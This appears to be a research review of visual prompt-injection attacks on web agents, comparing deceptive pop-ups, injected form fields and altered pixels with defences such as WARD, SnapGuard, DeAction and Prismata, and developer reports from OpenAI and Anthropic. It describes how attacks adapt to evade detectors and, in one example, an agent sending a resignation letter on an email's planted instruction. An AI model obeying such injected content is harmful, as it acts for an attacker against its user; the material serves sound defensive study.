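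The pop-up's button carries one of three payloads: an immediate file download, a sign-in form that the attacker controls, or a page with a single button for granting a permission. The payload depends only on the button's address, so any pop-up can carry any payload, and a button presented as a security check may start a download. Combining the pop-ups and payloads gives 180 pages for each type of agent. Zhang and colleagues ran each page three times, for 540 runs per defence. Both the browser-use agent and the screenshot-only agent used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

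### Diversion, engagement and compromise

Zhang and colleagues measure how far each attack gets. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page. Engagement means it tries to do something there, such as clicking or typing, even if it only clicks on empty space. Compromise means it does what the attacker wanted, by requesting the file, typing any text on the sign-in page, or granting the permission.

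Timing matters because a defence can interrupt the run. If $\alpha$ is the step at which the defence first raises an alarm or blocks an action (infinite if it never does), $u_s$ is the page's address at step $s$, and $a_s$ is the agent's action, then

$$\text{Diversion: } u_s \text{ is on the attacker's site for some } s \le \alpha$$

$$\text{Engagement: } u_s \text{ is on the attacker's site and } a_s \text{ is an interaction, for some } s < \alpha$$

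The signs differ because at step $\alpha$ the agent has already seen the page but can't act on it. The compromise must also happen before the alarm.

Downloads have no landing page, so they count only towards compromise, which is why the compromise rate can be higher than the engagement rate. Without a defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, interacted with it in 84.7% of those runs and completed the attack in 83.9%. It requested the file in every download run. The overall compromise rate was therefore $(2 \times 83.9 + 100)/3$, or 89.3%.

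Separating the stages also avoids crediting a defence for the agent's own failures. In 15.3% of the runs with a landing page, the undefended browser-use agent reached the page and then did nothing there. Without this undefended baseline, a detector that never raised an alarm would appear to have stopped those attacks.

### The same defences on two kinds of pop-up

Zhang and colleagues ran the same defences on VPI-Bench's pop-ups. The table compares compromise rates on those explicit pop-ups and on the ordinary-looking ones, before the attacker adapts to any defence.

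| Defence | Explicit, browser-use | Ordinary, browser-use | Explicit, screenshot-only | Ordinary, screenshot-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | 82.7% | 92.0% |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87.0% | 0% | 91.5% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 24.3% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 32.7% | 60.9% |
| Three written warnings | 35.1% to 38.0% | 89.4% to 93.7% | 67.3% to 69.2% | 96.5% to 98.7% |
| In-context defence | 36.3% | 90.9% | 0% | 36.9% |

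It is fairest to compare each defence with the undefended agent in the same column, because the explicit attacks involved different work. The undefended browser-use agent tried to follow the explicit instructions in 98.8% of runs. It completed 59 of the 63 attacks that only required uploading a file, but 1 of the 108 that also required deleting or editing one. Its low overall completion rate of 35.1% is another case of "security by incompetence". For the screenshot-only agent, the explicit figures cover only its first click on 52 download pages.

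#### WARD

The zeros for WARD-2B independently confirm *WARD*'s reported result on VPI-Bench. WARD-2B also cut the browser-use agent's attempts on those pages from 98.8% to zero, so it did more than interrupt attacks that would have failed anyway. On the ordinary-looking pop-ups, however, it prevented only about 12 of the browser-use agent's 482 compromises and 3 of the screenshot-only agent's 497. The smaller WARD model did no better.

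Zhang and colleagues argue that a defence can miss the harm when the visible request looks legitimate and the screenshot doesn't show the destination. WARD's training data may add to the problem, because only its malicious examples involve an attacker's goal. A notice asking the user to sign in again states no harmful goal, so it resembles the harmless examples. Training WARD not to flag every pop-up may also have taught it to accept notices like this.

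The three older detectors that Zhang and colleagues took from WAInjectBench flagged neither kind of pop-up, so hiding the attacker's goal did not change their results.

#### SnapGuard

SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for unusually uniform detail and suspicious phrases, had the lowest compromise rates. But nearly all its alarms came from the image check. According to Zhang and colleagues, the browser-use screenshots had uniform borders that pushed most pages below SnapGuard's threshold, so it raised an alarm before the agent clicked.

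SnapGuard usually flagged the attack later with the screenshot-only agent. The agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one but never interacted with it, because the sign-in and permission pages were so plain that SnapGuard flagged them immediately. All remaining compromises were downloads. SnapGuard stopped only about 30 of the 161 downloads that the undefended agent requested, because the harmful click came before there was a plain page to flag.

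This protection depends on how the test pages look and has little to do with whether they are malicious. Du and colleagues describe malicious images as having sharp detail along only a few rigid edges, but a simple, genuine sign-in form has the same feature. SnapGuard raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs, half on clean pages and half on pages with a cookie banner. The test didn't include genuine sign-in pages, where this kind of false alarm seems most likely.

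#### DeAction

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones et al., 2026) presents DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task before the agent carries it out. Zhang and colleagues found that it mainly blocked clicks on the notification and browser-extension pop-ups, because these had nothing to do with the task. Those pop-ups make up a third of the pages. Blocking every click on them and nothing else would have lowered the screenshot-only agent's compromise rate from 92.0% to about 61%, almost exactly the observed rate.

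This result fits a distinction in *When Bots Take the Bait*, a study of social engineering against web agents, between requests that conflict with the user's goal and requests that only seem consistent with it. Installing an extension does not help find a hotel, but signing in again might well be necessary. A guard that compares the click with the task therefore has good reason to allow the sign-in, unless it also checks whether the notice is genuine.

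DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of the browser-use agent's 60 harmless runs, compared with 5 of 60 for the screenshot-only agent. Some of the 43 may be due to the test pages. If a clean page is just a picture of a website, the agent can't make progress on it and may start doing things that really are off-task.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeAction's original guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B. Ning and colleagues used models at least four times as large in their tests, and report cutting attack success by more than 90% on another benchmark, RedTeamCUA. The results here may therefore underestimate what DeAction can do with a stronger model.

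#### Warnings and worked examples

The written warnings didn't help against the ordinary-looking pop-ups, but on the explicit download pages they reduced the screenshot-only agent's compromises from 43 of 52 to 35 or 36. A warning to reject instructions that conflict with the user's task might help against an open command to download a file, but it doesn't clearly apply to a routine security check. This doesn't explain why the screenshot-only agent's compromise rate was still 98.7% with the warning to ignore pop-ups, which should have covered every page.

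In-context defence cut the screenshot-only agent's compromise rate from 92.0% to 36.9%. According to Zhang and colleagues, its worked examples led the agent to dismiss similar pop-ups. The examples also showed an agent refusing to enter a password. In 19.4% of the defended runs with a landing page, the agent interacted with the attacker's page but didn't complete the attack. This partial outcome never occurred without the defence.

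The same method didn't help the browser-use agent, whose compromise rate was 90.9%. The pop-ups' ordinary appearance probably doesn't explain this, since the method didn't help that agent against explicit pop-ups either. Yang and colleagues had done far better against explicit pop-ups with GPT-4o and numbered boxes on the screenshot. The smaller model, different examples and different way of choosing elements could all have contributed to the failure.

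With in-context defence, the screenshot-only agent's first click still landed inside the pop-up on 18 of the 52 explicit download pages. Those clicks were harmless because they all missed the download button, so the 0% result does not show that the agent ignored the pop-ups.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Zhang and colleagues then gave the attacker a description of each defence, feedback on its responses, and up to ten attempts per page. They tested the chosen version of each page in three new runs. The average compromise rate was 91.99% for the browser-use agent and 91.87% for the screenshot-only agent.

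These averages make adaptation look more important than it was for most defences. The same averages for the fixed pages are about 81% for the browser-use agent and 78% for the screenshot-only agent, so most defences had already failed. Some of the increase also came from pop-ups that were better at persuading the agent. One detector had never raised an alarm, so the attacker had nothing to avoid, but the browser-use agent's compromise rate still rose from 89.3% to 95.6%.

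Adaptation mattered most where a defence had worked against the fixed pages.

| Defence and agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshot-only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction, screenshot-only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence, screenshot-only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard lost most of its protection, as one would expect if it had been responding to the layout of the test pages. DeAction and in-context defence kept some of theirs, and did best when the attack ended in an action they were designed to question. With the browser-use agent, DeAction limited compromises on the permission pages to 43.3%, because it rejected granting a permission more often than typing into a form. In-context defence limited the screenshot-only agent's compromises on the sign-in pages to 46.7%, because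 its examples show an agent refusing to enter a password.

The attack could also succeed when a pop-up visibly didn't match its destination. Averaged across defences, the fixed browser-extension pop-up compromised the browser-use agent 49.7% of the time when it led to a sign-in form and 87.3% when it started a download. The agent has a second chance to notice that something is wrong when it sees an unexpected sign-in form, but not after it clicks to start a download.

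### The price of retraining WARD

Zhang and colleagues trained the WARD-2B detector on the new attacks, and the compromise rate fell to zero for both agents. They then tested it on harmless versions of the same pages, in which the pop-up contained a legitimate notice. The table shows how often each version of the detector flagged these harmless pop-ups.

| Harmless pop-ups | Original WARD-2B | Retrained WARD-2B |
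|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveVPI, screenshot-only | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| AdaptiveVPI, browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| VPI-Bench, screenshot-only | 0% | 45.6% |
| VPI-Bench, browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |

If the errors were independent, a screenshot-only agent that saw three harmless notices during a task would have about a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. For the browser-use agent, the chance would be almost 99%. A user who turned the detector off in frustration would lose its protection against the explicit attacks too.

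The false alarms on VPI-Bench suggest that WARD had learned to distrust pop-ups in general. Some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable when harmful and harmless pages look alike. If TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le d$$

where $d$ measures how different the two kinds of page are in the information the detector receives. It is 0 if they have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. When a genuine sign-in notice and a fake one produce the same screenshot, a detector that sees only screenshots must flag both or neither. More training can change which mistake it makes, but it can't supply the missing destination.

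The harmless notices in this test were worded differently from the malicious ones, so a better detector might tell them apart more reliably. Zhang and colleagues describe retraining on attack pages but don't mention adding matching harmless examples, which might have reduced the false alarms. The perfect score against attacks may also be inflated, since it seems to come from the same pages they used for retraining. They report no test in which an attacker adapts to the retrained version.

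Giving the detector the address the button links to would help, though an unfamiliar address isn't proof of an attack, because many legitimate websites send users to another company's domain to sign in.

### Mock pages and a small model

The test pages probably make the agents look somewhat more vulnerable than they would be on a real site. The website behind each pop-up is a picture, and the pop-up has only one button. An agent that ignored the pop-up would have little else to click and couldn't finish the user's task. This matters most for written warnings, which depend on the agent choosing to do something else, and much less for WARD, which only had to judge whether the page was malicious.

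The compromise measure also counts more than actual harm, since it includes file requests even if the download doesn't finish. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker with more than ten attempts could do better, so the adaptive rates aren't an upper limit.

The two agents also saw the pages at different sizes and with different sign-in layouts, so we can't attribute the gap between 90.9% and 36.9% for in-context defence to the type of agent alone. SnapGuard's response to the borders in the browser-use screenshots shows how much such a detail can affect a result.

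The main agent used a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the models behind leading commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had compromised this model in at least two of three runs and tested them on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average compromise rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, but these rates apply only to the attacker's best pages. A few attacks failed because of unusual model behavior. For example, the screenshot-only agent using Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button in the browser-extension pop-up, which kept its compromise rate on that pop-up to 33.3%.

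Other studies suggest that the weakness isn't limited to small models. *When Bots Take the Bait* tested five open-source agent frameworks, all using the 2024 model GPT-4o, on pages that relied on false urgency, forged identities and similar tricks. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. The paper's defence, which compares the page and the action with the user's request, reduced the success rate by up to 78.1% on average, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

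The closest match is *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied pop-ups that present signing in as a necessary step before the agent can continue. The attacker knows neither the user's task nor how the agent works. The attack succeeded on average 86% of the time across language models and 79% across agent designs. An attack counted as a success only if the agent entered the user's sensitive information on the attacker's page, which is a stricter test than typing any text. The attacker also had more control, because the agent was working on the attacker's copy of a real website. An advertiser on a genuine site would have less freedom, although in AdaptiveVPI the pop-up and the page behind its button were usually enough.

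## Filtering the page and checking each action

A detector can find little to recognise in the wording of a malicious sign-in notice that looks routine, so a defence has to rely on something else, as two designs from 2026 do. Prismata, from the University of California, Berkeley, estimates who wrote each part of a page and limits what the agent can read and click there. DeAction leaves the page unchanged and checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's task.

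### How Prismata labels a page

A security program can tell from the name that a tool called "send email" sends email. But a web agent only issues commands such as "click element 101", and the page determines whether that click buys a bow tie or resets a password. *Prismata* points out that a defence therefore has to read the page to judge the click, and an attacker may have written part of that page.

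Prismata limits this exposure by showing its models very little of the page at a time. HTML elements are nested in a tree. For example, a page might contain a header, which contains a menu, which contains a link. The elements from the top of the tree down to the link are the link's critical path. For every link, button and form field, a language model called the action gate receives only the user's task and that element's critical path, and decides whether the element is within the task's scope.

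Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a bow tie, and a review on the product page tells the agent to reset her password. The account settings are in the site's menu, so the path to them doesn't pass through the review. The gate disables them because the purchase doesn't require them. It doesn't take the review's text as input, so the attacker's wording has no effect on what it disables.

Other elements, such as a link in a seller's product listing, do have an outsider's text on their path. Prismata handles these with a second check based on the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for keeping untrusted data from corrupting trusted data. A language model works down the tree and labels each element as the work of the site's developer, a user, a hosted seller or an external party such as an advertiser. Its input is the element and everything above it, but nothing beside or below it. No element can receive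 a more trusted label than the element that contains it. When the model reaches a sign of outside content, such as the heading "Customer Reviews", everything underneath gets the lower label without being passed to the model.

A separate model receives only the user's task, with no page content, and decides which kinds of author the task requires. Finding the best-reviewed bow tie requires reviews, so Prismata keeps them but makes them read-only. Cancelling a subscription doesn't, so it removes them. Each element $e$ ends up with the stricter of the two permissions:

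$$\text{cap}(e) = \min\left(\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{Biba}}(e)\right)$$

Ordinary code then enforces the result. It deletes the text marked for removal from what the agent receives, takes away the reference numbers of read-only elements, and rejects any action that exceeds an element's permission, so the agent can't click a locked button even if it believes the attacker.

### Where the labels can fail

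An attacker can influence both checks only if their text lies on an element's path and nothing above it signals outside content. To find out how often this happens, the Berkeley team had language models label 5,664 saved pages. Of 90,408 paths to outside content, 1,086 (1.2%) led to something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 of those (0.10% of all the paths), nothing above the outside content signaled it.

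The 0.10% is a share of all paths, but attackers don't choose paths at random. Of the 1,086 cases where outside text had something clickable beneath it, 8.7% had no warning sign, and an attacker could look for one of these. The damage would still be local. Text in a review can only affect the labels of elements beneath it, so it might unlock the attacker's own link but not the account settings.

*Prismata* lowers the estimate further, to 0.017%, by excluding 79 ordinary links. It argues that following a link within a well-built site changes nothing, and that links to other sites are outside the scope of the attacks it studies. But the pop-ups in its own tests lead to another site, as do most of the ordinary-looking pop-ups that defeated WARD, so the 0.10% and 8.7% figures are more relevant to those attacks.

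### Prismata's results

The main test used GPT-5.4 mini as an agent on WebArena's copies of real websites. The agent worked from the accessibility tree, and an attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Pop-up | Attack success, without and with Prismata | User's task completed, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a one-click shortcut | 63.9% / 2.1% | 11.2% / 24.4% |
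| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% / 0% | 2.3% / 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% / 0% | 0% / 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% / 0.7% | 4.5% / 23.0% |
| No attack | not applicable | 29.9% / 26.6% |

When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Overly strict labels probably explain much of the loss. When compared with an expert's labels on 20 ordinary pages, the most cautious model let through almost nothing the expert would have rejected, but it also blocked about 17% of the elements the expert would have kept.

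The team also tried versions of the pop-ups that adapt to the defence. These succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata and in none with it. But the test had only 20 tasks, so a true success rate as high as 14% could still produce no successes. A test on WASP's planted instructions provides even weaker evidence, because the undefended agent fell for only one of the 21 attacks in one setting and none in the other.

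Running three extra models is fairly expensive. For 20 tasks, the model cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and it would have been about $4.55 without reusing earlier labels. The total time for model requests rose to about two and a half times the original. Some of these requests run at the same time, so the user's wait might grow by less.

### How DeAction checks an action

Ning and colleagues count an action as aligned if the agent is acting for the user and not on somebody else's instruction, the action has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and it plausibly helps with the task, even indirectly. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned. An action can fail these conditions because of an attack or the agent's own mistake, so a guard that applies them doesn't need a list of known attacks.

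DeAction starts with a quick check that approves obvious steps, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email. Actions that this check can't clearly approve go to a slower analysis, which looks for deceptive instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its result and compares all this with the user's request. DeAction stores earlier steps as short written summaries, which worked better and took less time in tests than the original screenshots.

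When DeAction rejects an action, it tells the agent why and asks for another, up to three times. This matters because DeAction raises many false alarms. Ning and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,264 human-labelled actions, 1,000 of them misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Instant as its model, DeAction caught 86.4% of the misaligned actions, and 73.4% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the aligned actions. With the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking, it flagged only about 7% of the aligned actions but caught fewer of the misaligned ones (76.8%).

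The live tests used GPT-5.1 Instant. The attacks came from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that plants instructions in web content, and the ordinary tasks came from OSWorld.

| Agent | Attack success, without and with DeAction | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% / 6% | 44% / 76% | 42.9% / 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% / 4% | 82% / 84% | 26.0% / 30.7% |
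| OpenCUA-72B | 32% / 2% | 48% / 60% | 39.0% / 39.6% |

Against the same attacks on OpenCUA, a written warning lowered the attack success rate only to 24%, and the text detector PromptArmor lowered it to 26%. Two earlier guards that also compare actions with the task lowered it to 22%. DeAction took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step, about a quarter of the time.

Ordinary performance hardly changed despite the false alarms, probably because the agent could try again. Across the live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent then produced an acceptable action in 78% of those cases. Zhang and colleagues, whose ordinary-looking pop-ups got past DeAction more than half the time, ended each run at the first blocked action, so their agents could not try again.

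DeAction's effectiveness also depends on how many bad actions an attack needs. If it catches each bad action 86% of the time and its errors are independent, an attack that needs only one, such as a click on a pop-up that starts a download, gets past it 14% of the time, and an attack that needs two gets past it about 2% of the time. Its errors are unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that fools it once may fool it again. Ning and colleagues list well-disguised instructions, misread click coordinates and too narrow a view of what a task involves among the causes of DeAction's failures.

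### What each design should stop

The table separates what researchers have tested from what follows only from how the two systems work.

| Attack | Prismata | DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a post or review | Should block actions outside the task (barely tested) | Blocked most (tested) |
| Pop-up in an advertising slot | Removed or locked most manipulative pop-ups (tested); should remove ordinary-looking ones too (inferred) | Depends on whether the click seems to serve the task (tested) |
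| Compromised site owner | No protection promised (stated in the paper) | Should stop visibly off-task actions only (inferred) |
| False field that matches the task | Should let it through (inferred) | Should let it through (inferred) |
| Altered pixels | Doesn't protect the image (stated); may block off-task clicks (inferred) | May block off-task clicks (inferred) |

Prismata looks most promising against attacks placed in advertising slots. If the task requires no external content, Prismata removes the advertisement regardless of its content, so it should remove a false sign-in notice as well as an explicit command. This depends on labelling the slot correctly, which should usually be possible because advertisements often load in a separate frame. Prismata might also remove a genuine sign-in window from another company.

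That protection currently applies only to text. A screenshot-only agent would still see the advertisement and could click it by coordinates. The program could blank out that part of the image, and *Prismata* mentions extending its labels to screenshots but doesn't implement this. DeAction works with screenshots, but it mostly lets sign-in notices through.

Prismata's main assumption, that the site itself is honest, fails when the site owner is compromised. The owner writes the headings and class names that Prismata uses to identify outsiders, so the owner can present an attack as the developer's own content. DeAction doesn't rely on the page's structure, so it could still reject an order to send the user's files somewhere. But it would probably allow a click on a genuine-looking button whose address the owner had changed.

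The false field in EIA should get past both defenses. A user who wants to trade in old equipment needs to enter a first name, so the action gate should allow a first-name field. Prismata also judges each element separately, which keeps out injected instructions but prevents it from detecting that the form has two first-name fields. It can discard invisible parts of the page to save work, which might remove a transparent field by accident. DeAction should also allow the agent to type a first name, because the task calls for one. It has a better chance against the version of EIA that steals the user's whole request, because it is odd to type a copy of the request into a booking form.

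Prismata does not protect against altered pixels, and according to the paper, such attacks would still work on agents that take images. Its action gate might limit the harm, however, because it takes only text as input, not the image. If an altered photograph steers the agent towards the account settings during a shopping task, the gate should already have disabled them. The gate would not help against WebMirage, where the agent picks the attacker's product over a similar one, because the task itself requires choosing a product.

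DeAction does process the picture, using its own model. Pixel changes computed for the agent's model usually transfer poorly to other models, so DeAction might process the page as an ordinary one and detect that the click makes no sense. An attacker who had the parameters of both models could try to mislead both. DeAction would also have trouble with WebMirage, for the same reason as Prismata.

### What developers report about their own agents

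OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of protection. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its protections included systems to detect and block attack campaigns, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searched for new attacks. OpenAI trained a language model to write attacks, and the model could test each one on a simulated copy of the agent and revise it after reading the agent's reasoning. In one attack, an email in the user's inbox instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent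 to resist the attacks found in this search.

The post gives no success rates. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering.

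Some of its advice doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An agent that isn't logged in can't send email from the user's account, and one that asks before sending gives the user a chance to stop the resignation letter. Neither measure would help much against a false form field, because the user has already given the agent the details to enter.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a computer-use test in which an automated attacker adapted its attacks to 14 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. If the attacker made 200 attempts per scenario, as in the card's coding test, about 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded, or 7.5%. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the overall rate to 0.25%, but the scenario was still vulnerable.

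Opus 5's result is a large improvement on models from earlier in the year. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, when it worked in a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, compared with one for Opus 5.

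Browser use has improved too. According to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and it is weak evidence about kinds of attack the test didn't include. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) is more cautious. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, he writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Anthropic (2026) has since released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

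Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic also ran a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, which it helped develop with the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The test covered coding and other tools as well as graphical interfaces. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but ran the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

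Few other developers publish comparable figures. In a comparison from around mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered injection tests only through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had results for AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

Anthropic groups its results by where the agent works, such as a browser or a whole desktop, not by attack family. Its card defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in what the agent reads, so a low rate of successful injections doesn't show that an agent would resist a false form label.

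The same gap could affect Anthropic's layered defences. One layer, which it calls probes, inspects incoming content for anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a second layer blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. That argument works well for an injected instruction to delete files, which either layer could catch. But an ordinary sign-in notice might pass both for the same reason: neither the notice nor the click looks dangerous.

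## Whether the families are distinct categories

Anthropic groups its prompt-injection results by product, while researchers have named at least five families of attack on what an agent sees. Which practice makes more sense depends on whether a defence's record against one family predicts its record against the others. The case for keeping the families apart has four steps:

1. Attacks differ in the evidence that gives them away.
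2. Each defence relies on some of that evidence and ignores the rest.
3. Success against one family therefore doesn't imply success against another.
4. Researchers should therefore define the families separately and test a defence on each.

### How strong the argument is

The claim that the families leave different evidence holds up well. A planted instruction contains a command, which is out of place in a product review. EIA's invisible field usually contains no command, but the page's structure lists two fields where the screenshot shows one. An altered photograph leaves only faint irregularities in its pixels. An ordinary-looking pop-up may leave no evidence except an unfamiliar address in the HTML.

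Defences seem to use only part of this evidence. PromptArmor, for example, depends on finding commands, so it misses EIA's false labels. Yang and colleagues found that warnings made distracting advertisements succeed less often but injected fields succeed more often.

The step from there to separate results is valid but modest. Let $E_a$ be the evidence that attack $a$ leaves in the input, and $D$ the evidence that a defence checks. The defence can recognise the attack only if

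$$E_a \cap D \neq \varnothing$$

A defence that catches one attack may well catch another, but somebody has to test it on the second attack. Some defences check evidence that many attacks share. DeAction, for example, compares each action with the user's task, so it can reject a click on an irrelevant advertisement for the same reason as an order to delete files.

The final step is the weakest because it assumes that the divisions between families match differences in the evidence that attacks leave. If two pop-ups leave different evidence, a single result for pop-ups could mislead a developer as much as a single result for all attacks.

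### Four ways to draw the lines

Liu and colleagues sort attacks by who the attacker is, what the attacker can change and know, and which channels the attack contaminates. This helps a developer work out which attacks can reach a given agent. It is less useful for predicting detection, since their table puts all the EIA texts in one row, whether or not they contain a command. The table also lists the same attacker, knowledge and channels for WASP and VPI-Bench, and it lists the screenshot as contaminated in every attack. It omits raw HTML from the pop-up's channels, although Liu and colleagues built their pop-ups by editing the website's source.

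*ANGLER*, from October 2026, divides attacks by their place on the page, but its categories also differ in message. An "indirect prompt injection" sits in ordinary content, such as a post or support message. A pop-up covers the page and is usually presented as a required check. A "distraction" is a notice or banner beside the task, typically a warning that the page is out of date. An advertisement offers a shortcut or an assistant. All four serve a malicious goal, so this "distraction" differs from the harmless but irrelevant content that Ma and colleagues studied.

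Yang and colleagues divide attacks by whether a person can perceive them, which puts most of the families on one side. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a similarly broad class, "visual semantic hijacking", for forged system alerts and other deceptive but meaningful interface elements. They collected 1,083 attacked task records from websites, desktops, phones, documents and video. A prompt that prioritized safety lowered the attack success rate, but not to zero. Because this result covers the whole class, it can't show which attacks the prompt stopped.

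Zhang and colleagues mention a case that complicates any distinction based on perception, in which an attacker plants instructions by altering an image's pixels. The instructions become visible only after a program shrinks the image, so a person looking at the original sees nothing wrong, while the agent receives readable text. The attacker has to calculate the pixels, but the calculation targets the resizing step and requires no access to the agent's model.

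The fourth approach classifies attacks by whether the content commands the agent, mislabels something or distracts it. Han and colleagues use a coarser version, separating attacks in which the agent follows an injected instruction or cue from those that change how it picks out an element in the image. Their first group includes both EIA and pop-ups, even though obeying a command is different from believing a label.

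Even the names of the families vary between papers. *MobileProbe* (2026) uses "environmental injection attack" for any malicious instruction in what a phone agent sees, not only for injected HTML elements. It also notes that Android's separation of apps largely prevents an outsider without special privileges from inserting invisible HTML. A hidden entry of the kind that fooled MobileRun would normally have to come from the app's own developer.

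*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, assigns each attack to one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism, and records the delivery channel and insertion point separately. "Prompt injection and action hijacking" is one class and "computer-use and coding-agent attacks" is another, so a pop-up containing a command could go in either. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) avoids this choice by using dimensions that describe an attack's components, and acknowledges that these dimensions overlap and depend on each other. The table below treats the five families the same way.

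| Family | Who can place it | Where it sits | Channels it reaches | Can a person read it? | What it does | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Anyone who can post or send a message | Posts, reviews, emails | Usually all | Yes | Commands | The command |
| Pop-up | Site owner or advertiser | Over the page | Screenshot, usually page text too | Yes | Commands or misinforms | A command, a false source or the button's destination |
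| Injected field | Site owner | In or near a form | Accessibility tree and HTML | Only in the source | Mislabels, sometimes commands | A mismatch between structure and screenshot |
| Distracting content | Site owner, advertiser or another user | Almost anywhere | Usually all | Yes | Distracts | Irrelevance to the task |
| Altered pixels | Site owner, advertiser or anyone who can upload a picture | One picture or the whole page | Screenshot, sometimes captions | No | Steers the model | Faint irregularities, or an action that doesn't fit the task |

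The argument for distinct families depends on the last column. The pop-up has three entries in that column, which suggests that "pop-up" describes a place on the page more than a kind of attack.

### ANGLER's results by type

*ANGLER* is one of the few studies to run several types of attack on the same agents and score them the same way. Its tests use nine simulated websites, including versions of GitHub, Slack and Walmart. The agents receive a screenshot and an accessibility tree. A language model writes new attacks using feedback from earlier attempts, with 100 attempts per website for each of eight models.

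Most page attacks have two stages. A link or button draws the agent to another page, where more text is meant to get it to finish the malicious task. An attack succeeds only if the website's final state shows the unauthorised result, such as a sent message or a changed setting. *ANGLER* separately counts engagement, meaning that the agent used the first link or button. The table gives success and then engagement, in percent.

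| Agent's model | Pop-up | Ordinary content | Advertisement | Notice or banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.3 / 83.3 | 38.9 / 46.3 | 29.3 / 56.3 | 39.3 / 89.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 14.0 / 75.8 | 9.8 / 29.4 | 8.3 / 58.0 | 24.5 / 80.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.5 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.9 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 2.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 18.6 / 69.7 | 6.3 / 14.6 | 14.1 / 34.8 | 13.2 / 42.6 |
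| Qwen3-VL | 8.0 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 15.0 | 9.1 / 40.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.4 / 45.6 | 15.4 / 69.2 | 6.6 / 54.3 | 7.4 / 49.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 37.9 / 63.1 | 29.6 / 63.0 | 38.1 / 55.9 | 37.4 / 59.9 |
| All | 17.1 / 52.4 | 15.9 / 25.8 | 13.9 / 34.6 | 17.8 / 47.0 |

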